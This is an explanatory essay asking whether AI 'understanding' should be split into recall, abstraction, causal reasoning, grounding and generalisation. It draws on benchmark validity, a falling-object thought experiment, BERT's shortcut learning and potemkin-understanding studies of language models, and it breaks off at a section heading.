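# Should "understanding" in AI be split into recall, abstraction, causal reasoning, grounding and generalisation?

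## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI understands

Machine understanding is whatever grasp an artificial intelligence (AI) system has of the things it deals with, such as the meaning of a sentence or the reason a patient has a fever. Researchers disagree about whether today's systems have any such grasp, and much of the disagreement is more about what the word means than about the machines. Two people can accept the same test results and still give opposite answers, because one counts as understanding what the other counts as retrieval. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many of these disputes to differing assumptions about what understanding requires. One proposal is to replace the single verdict with separate tests of five capacities: recall, abstraction, causal reasoning, grounding and generalisation. A capacity here is something a system can do reliably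 across a range of conditions, as opposed to a single success on a test.

Whether an AI understands matters in practice. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing case and gets back an intriguing diagnosis. How far she should trust it depends on whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related, or is only parroting medical language. Some people freely say that such models "understand", while others insist on purely statistical descriptions. A third group considers the question idle so long as the outputs are good, but the doctor does not yet know whether this diagnosis is good.

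### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers first train the network to predict each next word or word fragment from the ones before it, using an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the result of this pretraining as a capable completion engine that cannot reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adapts the model using example conversations, human rankings of its answers and, for subjects such as mathematics, rewards for answers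 that a program can check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

No one writes rules of grammar or laws of physics into a language model during training. Some critics conclude that the model only predicts words and so cannot understand anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference a fallacy because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make the same point about evolution in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Its objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The training objective alone therefore does not settle whether a model understands, and researchers have to examine the trained model.

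Researchers mostly test for understanding in AI with standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score shows directly that the model got most of the word problems right, but how much it shows about mathematical reasoning depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure.

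### Understanding a language, a reason or a subject

The word "understand" covers several different achievements, and a claim about one of them can easily pass for a claim about another.

Understanding a language is competence with its words and grammar, and the case that language models have this competence is strong. Millière and Buckner describe a test in which researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would pick "is". Modern models pass tests like this across a wide range of constructions, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) says it is hard to maintain that frontier models do not understand language at all.

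Understanding why something happened means grasping what caused it. A homeowner who believes that an arsonist burned down her house, when faulty wiring caused the fire, does not understand why it burned down. Knowing the correct cause may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) reports the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She knows the cause, but Pritchard would expect her to keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull produces the tides.

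Understanding a subject, such as politics, the American Civil War or how engines work, is broader still. The philosopher Stephen Grimm likens such a subject to a structure whose parts depend on one another. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* contrasts this with a student who memorises facts from a textbook and knows a lot but seems to understand very little.

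A language model could parse every sentence of a cardiology textbook and be in that student's position. So "language models understand" is hardly a claim until someone specifies which system is meant and what it understands. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend putting every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target. S might be a class of systems, one trained model, a model with internet access, or a model together with a person giving it step-by-step hints. In that last case, the pair may understand a logic problem that neither would understand alone. Understanding also comes in degrees. Keller and Eisenmann object to critics who infer that a model lacks an ability altogether because it fails one kind of corresponding task that people pass.

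### Two systems that predict how far things fall

Even with S and T fixed, people can disagree, and Chen and colleagues have a small example that shows how. Two computer systems predict how far a falling object will travel in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, holds a table of observations: the distance an object fell in one second, in two seconds, and so on. The second, EQUATION, holds no observations and computes the distance from Newton's laws with the formula

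d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds, and g is the acceleration due to gravity near the earth's surface, about 9.8 metres per second per second. For a fall of 2 seconds, EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres. Given the same input, LOOK-UP finds the row for 2 seconds and returns the distance on record.

The formula leaves out air resistance, so the 19.6 metres it gives for a 2-second fall is somewhat more than a real object falls. The table contains measured distances, so it can be more accurate than the formula for the times it lists. On the assessment that Chen and colleagues imagine, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

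Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept the test scores of 83% and 76% but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, holding that performance on the test is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode holds that performance is only an indirect sign of understanding. She picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about, which is at best implicit in the table.

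Philosophers have argued over cases like EQUATION's, where a formula is strictly speaking false of real objects, so its falsity alone may not settle the matter for Dr Benchmark. Linda Zagzebski, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, uses the example of the standard figure for how fast things accelerate as they fall in a vacuum (32 feet per second per second, or g). The figure ignores every gravitational pull except the earth's, so it is not quite true, but she thinks it gives us more understanding for most purposes than the far more complicated truth would. Pritchard suggests instead that understanding can still require truth, because a scientist who uses an idealisation as an idealisation need not believe anything false. That defence is not obviously open to EQUATION, since nothing in the formula marks it as an idealisation.

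Later sections put further questions to these two systems.

### Four places to look for understanding

Chen and colleagues set out two core accounts of what understanding is, and two requirements that one could add to either. They do not choose among the resulting views.

On a model-based account, understanding depends on a system's internals, such as its representations and algorithms. EQUATION contains an explicit statement of how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. EQUATION would therefore count as understanding better, even over a range of times where their answers were identical. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends an account of this kind, which requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and its target, and reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that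 current systems often meet these conditions but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

The internals of a real network are much harder to read than a one-line formula. Chen and colleagues cite a network trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the state of the board from its internal activity. They also cite a network trained on taxi routes, which predicted routes well even though the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. A network might also contain a representation that it doesn't use. We would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a study found the law encoded in their brain.

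An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do. This supports Dr Benchmark's side if the ability in question is scoring well on that one assessment, but most researchers who test abilities care about new cases. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks both systems how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no row to return. An ability-based account can therefore also favour EQUATION, regardless of how it works inside. The harder problem is how much ability to infer from a finite number of successes. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? More tests narrow this down, but any attribution of ability still goes beyond them, which is one reason researchers end up examining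 a system's internal workings too.

The first added requirement concerns causal history. Suppose an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949". On this view, it is classifying the picture as a strawberry because the training pictures for class 949 were of strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. History can even separate cases that are otherwise alike. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex over many sessions, and sessions with a different but similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that it understands the first Alex and not the second is relying on history. The requirement also restores some of LOOK-UP's claim to understand falling objects. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to actual falling things, air resistance included, although what it understands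 on that basis would be narrow and would hardly extend to gravity.

The other possible requirement is experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she knows the word. Chen and colleagues find this requirement most plausible for understanding other people, such as someone who is grieving, and they note that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. They also suggest that experience may just be the only way to build the right internal model. In that case, the understanding would be the model itself, and experience would be a necessary cause of it. Requiring experience offers no ready way to tell EQUATION from LOOK-UP.

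### What understanding is, and what is only a sign of it

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr Decode has decoded its internal representations, Dr Benchmark has its benchmark results, a third scientist appeals to its training history, and the fourth to whether it experiences anything. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode differ over whether a test score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. If performance constitutes understanding, a system that performs well enough understands, and there is nothing more to find out. If performance is only evidence, a system could understand and still score badly, or score well without understanding. Almost any other finding can also be treated in either way. When the scientists' findings conflict, more data of the same kinds will not settle whose should take precedence, and they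 will talk past one another unless each says what they take understanding to be.

Researchers usually treat scores as evidence of a broader ability, whatever they say in theory. They credit a model with reasoning or with understanding law, not with understanding a particular list of test questions. The step from score to conclusion needs a justification, and one that holds for people may fail for machines. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands law, because people who earn one tend to have relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to handle unfamiliar cases. A language model can earn the same mark with no legal experience and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam tests in people. Millière and Buckner add that a model may succeed because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data, and that it may fail for reasons unrelated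 to the ability under test. John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's lookup-table machine are thought experiments about the same gap between fluent answers and understanding.

### Five capacities and three theses

The proposal to split understanding up works with these definitions:

- Recall is producing stored content, or a close variant of it, when cued.
- Abstraction is representing what different cases have in common, apart from their surface details.
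- Causal reasoning is working out what would follow from an intervention, or what would have happened had things been different.
- Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about.
- Generalisation is performing well on cases that differ from those seen in training.

The list mixes accounts that Chen and colleagues keep separate. Recall, causal reasoning and generalisation are things a system does, abstraction is partly about what it represents, and grounding is closest to causal history. The list leaves out experience.

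People who favour splitting understanding into a list of capacities may be defending any of three claims. The reporting thesis is that researchers should report test results for each capacity separately instead of giving one verdict on understanding. The constitution thesis is the stronger claim that understanding consists of these capacities and nothing more. The replacement thesis is that we can drop the word "understanding" once we have described the capacities.

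An argument for one of these may not support the others. Doctors report blood pressure and cholesterol separately without implying that health consists of the two. Similarly, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could sign a joint report (83% against 76% on the assessment, no answer against 30.6 metres at 2.5 seconds) and still disagree about which system understands. The constitution thesis doesn't guarantee the reporting thesis either. If understanding did consist of the five capacities, but they always rose and fell together, a single score would lose very little information.

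The replacement thesis does not follow from the constitution thesis either, since the discovery that water is H₂O gave nobody a reason to stop saying "water". Queloz and Beckmann also argue that a doctor who gives up the word "understanding" will still have to tell pattern-matching that tracks a disease's causal structure from pattern-matching that follows superficial correlations, and will trust only the first. In doing so, they say, she reintroduces the concept of understanding without the word. If they are right, people will keep using the word or a successor to it, and researchers can still report their results one capacity at a time.

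## The argument for testing separate capacities

The case for the reporting thesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ordinary word "understanding" covers several capacities.
2. In people these capacities usually come together, so one is a fair sign of the rest.
3. In machines they can come apart.
4. So a single verdict on whether a machine understands is misleading, and researchers should report each capacity separately.

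Most of the ideas behind the argument for testing separate capacities are older than large language models. Researchers made parts of it in the 1970s and 1980s about programs that could do very little.

### Does the word cover several capacities?

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) that the ordinary concept of understanding covers a complex cluster of capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines have different subsets of it. He thought it pointless to ask which subset real understanding requires, because the everyday word isn't that precise. He gave about a dozen typical conditions for saying that something uses symbols with understanding, rather than a definition. They include being able to build complex symbols out of simple ones, link symbols to objects, notice that two stored descriptions conflict, draw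 inferences, add new symbols when the old ones run out, and form goals.

An ordinary computer of 1985 met several of these conditions. An instruction in its program referred to a location in memory, in the modest sense that it made the machine do something to that location, which nothing in a filing cabinet can do. But the computer had no desires, so nothing it stored mattered to it. Sloman judged whether such a machine really understands by what it would be good for. He said it might understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but nobody should entrust it with running a large company or minding children.

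Understanding a language and understanding a reason differ mainly in their object, so the difference supports the premise less than it seems to. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes seven senses of "understanding", but many of them also differ mainly in their object. Sloman's list is better evidence because it concerns one sense, understanding symbols, and still contains a dozen conditions that a system could meet or fail separately. Similarly, *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave three definitions and seven varieties of understanding in a single paper, because programs that satisfied one definition did not satisfy another.

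Someone could accept all of this and still hold that understanding is one thing. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe human understanding as based on concepts, meaning internal models of categories, situations and events that include causal knowledge. These models let people abstract, generalise, reason about what might have happened and explain themselves to others. Khalifa and colleagues discuss another unifying idea, that understanding is a kind of data compression, the ability to get a lot of information from a short hypothesis. On either view, the capacities all come from a single underlying thing.

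That narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. The argument requires only that people use several capacities to decide whether to apply the word "understanding", which is true even if one mechanism produces all of those capacities in humans. Whether a single mechanism produces them in a machine is a separate question.

### Is one capacity a sign of the rest in people?

Researchers have given language models psychological tests designed for humans, such as tests of reasoning or of working out what someone else believes. Mitchell and Krakauer come closest to stating the premise about people when they write that such tests may be reliable proxies for more general abilities in humans but not in AI systems. They offer no data on how strongly these abilities correlate in humans, but the premise is plausible. A person who can explain in her own words how a lease works can usually say what happens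 if the tenant leaves early.

A student can memorise a textbook without understanding it. According to Khalifa and colleagues, virtually all philosophers accept that this can happen even when the memorised explanation is correct. Benjamin Bloom's *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, which Blaha and colleagues discuss, likewise separates knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Schools find this separation useful largely because some pupils have knowledge but lack one or more of the others.

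The case for reporting these capacities separately would hold even if people often had some without the others. It would then be broader, because a single verdict would mislead about people too. The premise that the capacities usually go together in people mainly explains why a single verdict seems natural. It also helps explain why the bar exam is a problematic test for a language model. Teachers know how students cram and can set an unfamiliar question to catch it. They have far less experience with a system trained on a large part of the web, and it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to it.

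### Do they come apart in machines?

It is easy to show that a system can have one of these capacities without another. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, has perfect recall of its entries but returns nothing for a fall of 2.5 seconds. Sloman imagined a huge table prepared by a programmer who had anticipated all our questions. It could pass a collection of tests and still produce "nasty surprises later", because passing a finite set of tests does not establish the power to pass a wider range of possible ones. But both examples were designed to make this point, which matters in practice only if it also holds for systems that people use.

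Mitchell and Krakauer's main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers tested it on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which the model is given a short argument and has to pick which of two statements fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT came close to human performance. The researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the dataset to remove these correlations, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance.

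BERT used a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers on a test without the capacity the test is meant to measure. It did not have one part of understanding arguments and lack another, so the result is mostly evidence about the benchmark's construct validity. To show that two capacities are separable, a researcher needs a sound test of each and a system that is reliably good on one and poor on the other.

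More recent work comes nearer to that. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, finds language models weak at inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a default response when the situation calls for a different one. They often stick to patterns they learned earlier even after the context has changed. People generally have this ability, so an examiner who sees a person reason well can usually assume it is present. Researchers have also found models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it, and they call this potemkin understanding. But the survey also includes some evidence on the other side, since many of the models' errors are familiar human biases, and a failure that people share gives no reason to think that abilities are organised differently in machines.

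Evidence of this kind also ages quickly. In 2023 Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that the models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, showed only limited sparks of the abilities to abstract, generalise and reason counterfactually. Those models are now several generations old, and later ones may have closed many of the gaps. It remains possible for the capacities to differ, but researchers must measure again, for each generation of models, how much information a single verdict loses. If all five capacities had improved in step, separate reports would be accurate but add little. The argument depends most on the premise that a single verdict loses substantial information, and only current data can settle how well supported that premise is.

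Mitchell and Krakauer also raise the harder question of whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious, or solutions shortcuts, if a system used an enormous number of statistical correlations to do whatever human understanding lets people do. They suggest that such a system might have a new mode of understanding, in the sense of a way of getting results, and give as examples AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They expect large statistical models to do best on problems with a great deal of recorded knowledge, and human intelligence to do best on problems with little knowledge but strong causal mechanisms.

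Dividing understanding into modes is different from dividing it into five capacities, because two systems could score the same on every capacity and still work in different modes. A report on the five capacities would therefore still need a description of each system's mechanism.

### Does a single verdict mislead?

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, criticised bad habits in AI research, including giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". Researchers who name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND have assumed what they needed to show. McDermott advised them to name the loop G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, repeats another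 of McDermott's examples, in which a program that stores the link "happiness is a state of mind" looks much less impressive once "state of mind" is renamed G1073.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) also criticises the names of benchmarks, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on tests like these, one headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had beaten the human score on very limited versions of the skill, in many cases on tests that allowed shortcuts. A single verdict that a model "understands language" does harm in the same way, because readers will infer a good deal that nobody tested.

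Splitting "understanding" into five capacities would be little improvement if their names were inflated as well, and "causal reasoning" and "abstraction" can be wishful mnemonics too. The taxonomy of model capabilities in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) defines causal reasoning as the ability to identify and manipulate causal relationships, so as to predict the effects of interventions and evaluate counterfactuals. The benchmark listed beside that definition is StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A model could answer many of these without predicting the effect of any intervention.

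Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) proposes forbidding the disputed word and saying what it stands for. Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says it causes no auditory experiences, so they no longer disagree. But if one of them expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and the other doesn't, they disagree about the world whatever words they use. Yudkowsky advises describing "outward observables and interior mechanisms" rather than inventing a new word.

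By that standard, a report that gives a model a high mark for causal reasoning only replaces "understanding" with another term. A better report would record, for instance, that the model was given 100 unfamiliar plumbing diagrams, along with which valve had closed in each, and correctly predicted the change in pressure in 94. Readers of the essay reasonably worried about where to stop replacing words. One asked the others to describe "Friendly AI" without the word "friendly", was offered a phrase about "shared strong attractors" in human aspirations, and then wanted those words replaced too. Another pointed out that the method works only for people who already share enough clear words. A third suggested stopping once the experiment is described in enough detail for someone else to run it without asking questions, which suits AI testing well.

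A critic might also accept all three premises and still prefer a single verdict on understanding. Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, propose four tests and think that a system without understanding might pass some but would be unlikely to pass them all. A critic who agrees could require a system to pass every test before saying that it understands. This works for a system that passes them all, but when results are mixed, a bare "no" leaves out most of what a user would want to know.

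A reviewer of *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) raised a similar objection, suggesting that being able to say how things would have been different is sufficient for understanding. Barman and colleagues replied that some agents can explain a phenomenon but fail questions about how things would have been different. A test made up only of such questions would rate these agents no higher than agents that know nothing.

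### How far the argument reaches

The premises support the reporting thesis, and how strongly they do so depends on how much the capacities vary independently of one another in current systems. They do not establish the constitution thesis, because people can apply a word on the basis of several capacities without the word meaning those capacities and nothing else. Sloman's cluster view can sound like the constitution thesis, but he denied that any fixed set of capacities is the right one. He also held that it matters how a system produces its behaviour, which is why the giant lookup table worried him.

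Barman and colleagues come closer to the constitution thesis. They say that scientific understanding is, "or at least involves", an ability, and that it requires no particular mechanism, mental representation or consciousness. One of their reasons is that we judge people's understanding by exams and exercises, and rarely by inspecting what goes on inside them, so we should judge machines the same way. This conflicts with the second and third premises, since a machine that can do the tasks on an exam may be unable to do related ones. Their other reason, that different mechanisms might produce the same understanding, is better, but it shows only that no one mechanism is necessary.

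None of the writers behind the argument needs the replacement thesis. McDermott objected only to naming a program UNDERSTAND before someone had shown that it deserved the name. Yudkowsky recommends avoiding a word as a first step when it is causing philosophical difficulty, which allows for using it again later. Sloman comes closest to the thesis, since he doubted that existing English words could label all the possible cases. But he also expected that people would still want to ask whether a machine really thinks or feels, even after we had described in detail how it resembles a person and how it differs. He regarded that as ultimately an ethical question about how to treat such machines.

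### Earlier lists, and what the five capacities leave out

Several writers have drawn up lists of this kind, with different items. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities of someone who understands why something is so. Such a person can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, infer the outcome from the reason, and infer the reason from the outcome. They can also make both inferences in similar cases. For example, someone who understands why faulty wiring burned down one house can tell that another house with frayed cables is in danger.

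Bieger and Thórisson illustrate their four tests with an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays between its parts:

- **Prediction:** given the state of some parts at one time, the system works out the state of others. If the output of an AND gate was 1, both inputs must have been 1.
- **Goal achievement:** the system has to set one output to 1 by a deadline while keeping another point in the circuit at 0, and it controls only two of the three inputs.
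- **Explanation:** the system picks out the cause that matters. If one input to an AND gate was on all along and the other has just come on, the second explains why the output changed.
- **Re-creation:** the system builds the thing from other materials, such as an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

Barman and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own type of question. The lowest is retrieving information (what is the charge of the electron?). Above it is explaining (why do hedgehogs and bears both hibernate?). The highest is inferring how things would differ (what would happen to a weight bouncing on a spring if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke?).

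| Capacity | Hills | Bieger and Thórisson | Barman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Not on the list | No separate test | What-questions |
| Abstraction | Implied by handling similar cases | Explaining at different levels of detail | No separate test |
| Causal reasoning | Inferring outcome from reason and reason from outcome | Prediction, goal achievement, explanation | Why-questions and what-if questions |
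| Grounding | Not on the list | No separate test | No separate test |
| Generalisation | Making the same inferences in similar cases | Novel changes to the task; re-creation in new materials | Why-questions whose answers are hard to look up |

The five-part list mainly adds grounding, which none of the three earlier lists tests separately. It also treats recall as a result worth reporting, whereas Hills leaves it out and Barman and colleagues treat it as the lowest level. The five-part list omits explanation, which all three earlier lists include, even though asking for an explanation is probably the most common way people check one another's understanding. It also omits achieving goals and making things.

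Longer taxonomies suggest further gaps. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) includes compositionality, the ability to build complex ideas from simpler ones, and self-awareness, the ability to judge what one knows and whether one can solve a given task. Self-awareness might be the most useful item on any of these lists for the doctor with the puzzling case, because a model that can tell when it can't solve a case can warn her.

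The five items are also of different kinds, which affects how researchers could report them. Recall and causal reasoning are types of task, so a researcher can write questions for each. Generalisation is instead a standard that performance on a task may or may not meet. A system can meet it for causal questions about plumbing but fail it for causal questions about medicine. Abstraction partly explains how a system meets that standard.

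Grounding is different again, because two systems may differ in it and still answer every typed question alike. Sloman describes a program connected to cameras and mechanical arms, and a copy without the parts that handle them, connected only to a screen. He compares the copy to a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. He thought it could still think about the same world, since other agents can tell it things through the screen.

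Reporting five scores side by side would therefore be confusing, because a generalisation score has to be for generalising at something. A clearer report would give two results for each type of task, one on cases like those in training and one on cases that differ from them. It would separately describe what the system represents and how it is connected to those things. For LOOK-UP, the results would be accurate answers for the times in its table and none for the times between them. The description would be that its table contains only pairs of numbers, which came from real falling objects.

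## Recall, and the gap between stating an idea and using it

The physicist Richard Feynman (1997), in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, describes teaching a class of future science teachers in Brazil. He gave them strips of polaroid, which lets through only light polarised in a certain direction, and asked how to find that direction with a single strip. Nobody knew. He told them to look at the light reflected from the bay outside, and still nobody spoke. When he asked about Brewster's angle, they at once defined it as the angle at which light reflected from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised. They also knew which way such light is polarised. But they did not connect this with the bay until he told them to look at it through the polaroid and turn the strip.

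Feynman concluded that the students had memorised everything without knowing what it meant. They didn't realise that "a medium with an index" could be water, so they could define Brewster's angle when they heard the name but didn't think of it when they looked at the bay. The story is only Feynman's recollection, but he took the problem seriously enough to lecture on physics teaching in Brazil twice, in 1952 and 1963, according to *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil*.

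### Recalling an answer and recalling a method

Recall covers both exact and near copies of stored content, and it is easy to confuse with working an answer out from a stored method. Suppose someone asks a language model how many pencils Maya has left if she starts with 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 7. The model could arrive at 29 in any of these ways:

- **Verbatim retrieval:** the training text contained this question with its answer, and the model reproduces the answer.
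- **Retrieval of a near variant:** the training text contained a question about Tom, who had 3 crates of 12 apples and ate 7, and the model gives Tom's answer.
- **Working it out from a stored method:** the model has learned to multiply the number of containers by what each one holds and subtract what has gone, and it does this with Maya's numbers.

If Maya has 4 boxes of 15 and gives away 8, only the stored method gives the answer, 52. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, returns its entries verbatim. If its designers made it return the nearest row when it had no exact match, it would answer a question about 2.4 seconds with the distance for 2 seconds, a little under 20 metres. EQUATION would compute about 28 metres. EQUATION has stored something too, but it is a formula, not the answer.

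Recall also depends on the cue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent.

Having a method isn't always enough either. Feynman also listened to an oral entrance exam at an engineering school, where the examiners asked a student what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material. He said it comes out parallel but displaced, and he worked out by how much. Feynman later asked him what would happen to the image of something on a table if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle of the book, which is the rule for a mirror. He didn't recognise that the calculation he had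 just done correctly also applied to the glass book.

### Why a good exam for people can be a bad one for machines

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, study a similar gap in machines. A model has potemkin understanding when it passes a test that would show understanding in a person but does not understand the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't.

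The argument begins with why exams work for people. For the concept of a haiku, a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables, let X be the set of all relevant pieces of text, including possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). The correct interpretation is f\*. No teacher could check a pupil against f\* on everything in X, but exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. A pupil who thinks the pattern is five, eight and five will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

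Let F_h be the set of interpretations of a concept that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that if someone with an interpretation in F_h answers them all correctly, that interpretation must be the correct one. Suppose everybody either understands haikus, thinks the pattern is 5-8-5, or thinks any three-line poem is a haiku. Asking for a definition would tell these three groups apart, so that one question is a keystone.

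Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might have. A model might define a haiku as 5-7-5 and still accept 5-8-5 poems. Nobody in the example misunderstands haikus like that, so the keystone question would not detect it. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but disagrees on other items, and each of those items is a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. A weaker condition is enough, since the test works as long as models have no interpretations that people lack.

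A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an exam should still get about 95% on another random sample from it. But most users want help with other tasks, and we can infer how well the model will do on those from its exam score only if it has no potemkins.

### Measuring the gap

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku; 9 ideas from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and marked 94.2% correct. They then measured how often each model failed to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

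| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for that task so that 1 corresponds to chance. They did not double the rates for the other two tasks.

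The rates varied a lot between models and domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every one about psychological biases. Each of these last two results is based on only about ten answers, so the overall figures are more reliable.

A model might fail because it has a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or because its answers don't fit any single idea. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement, again so that 1 meant chance. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason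 at length before answering, scored 0.03.

These scores weaken the case for incoherence as a general explanation of potemkins. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored only 0.04 for incoherence but still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Its mistakes seem more likely to come from stable misconceptions, or from difficulty with the tasks, than from conflicting ideas of the same concept.

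Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needed no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. The researchers count any such disagreement as a misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. They report an average rate of 0.62 (with chance again at 1) and call it a lower bound, because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But they also had the models plant subtle errors in answers and then grade those answers, and a model that misses such an error may understand the concept but proofread poorly.

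### How far the potemkin results can be trusted

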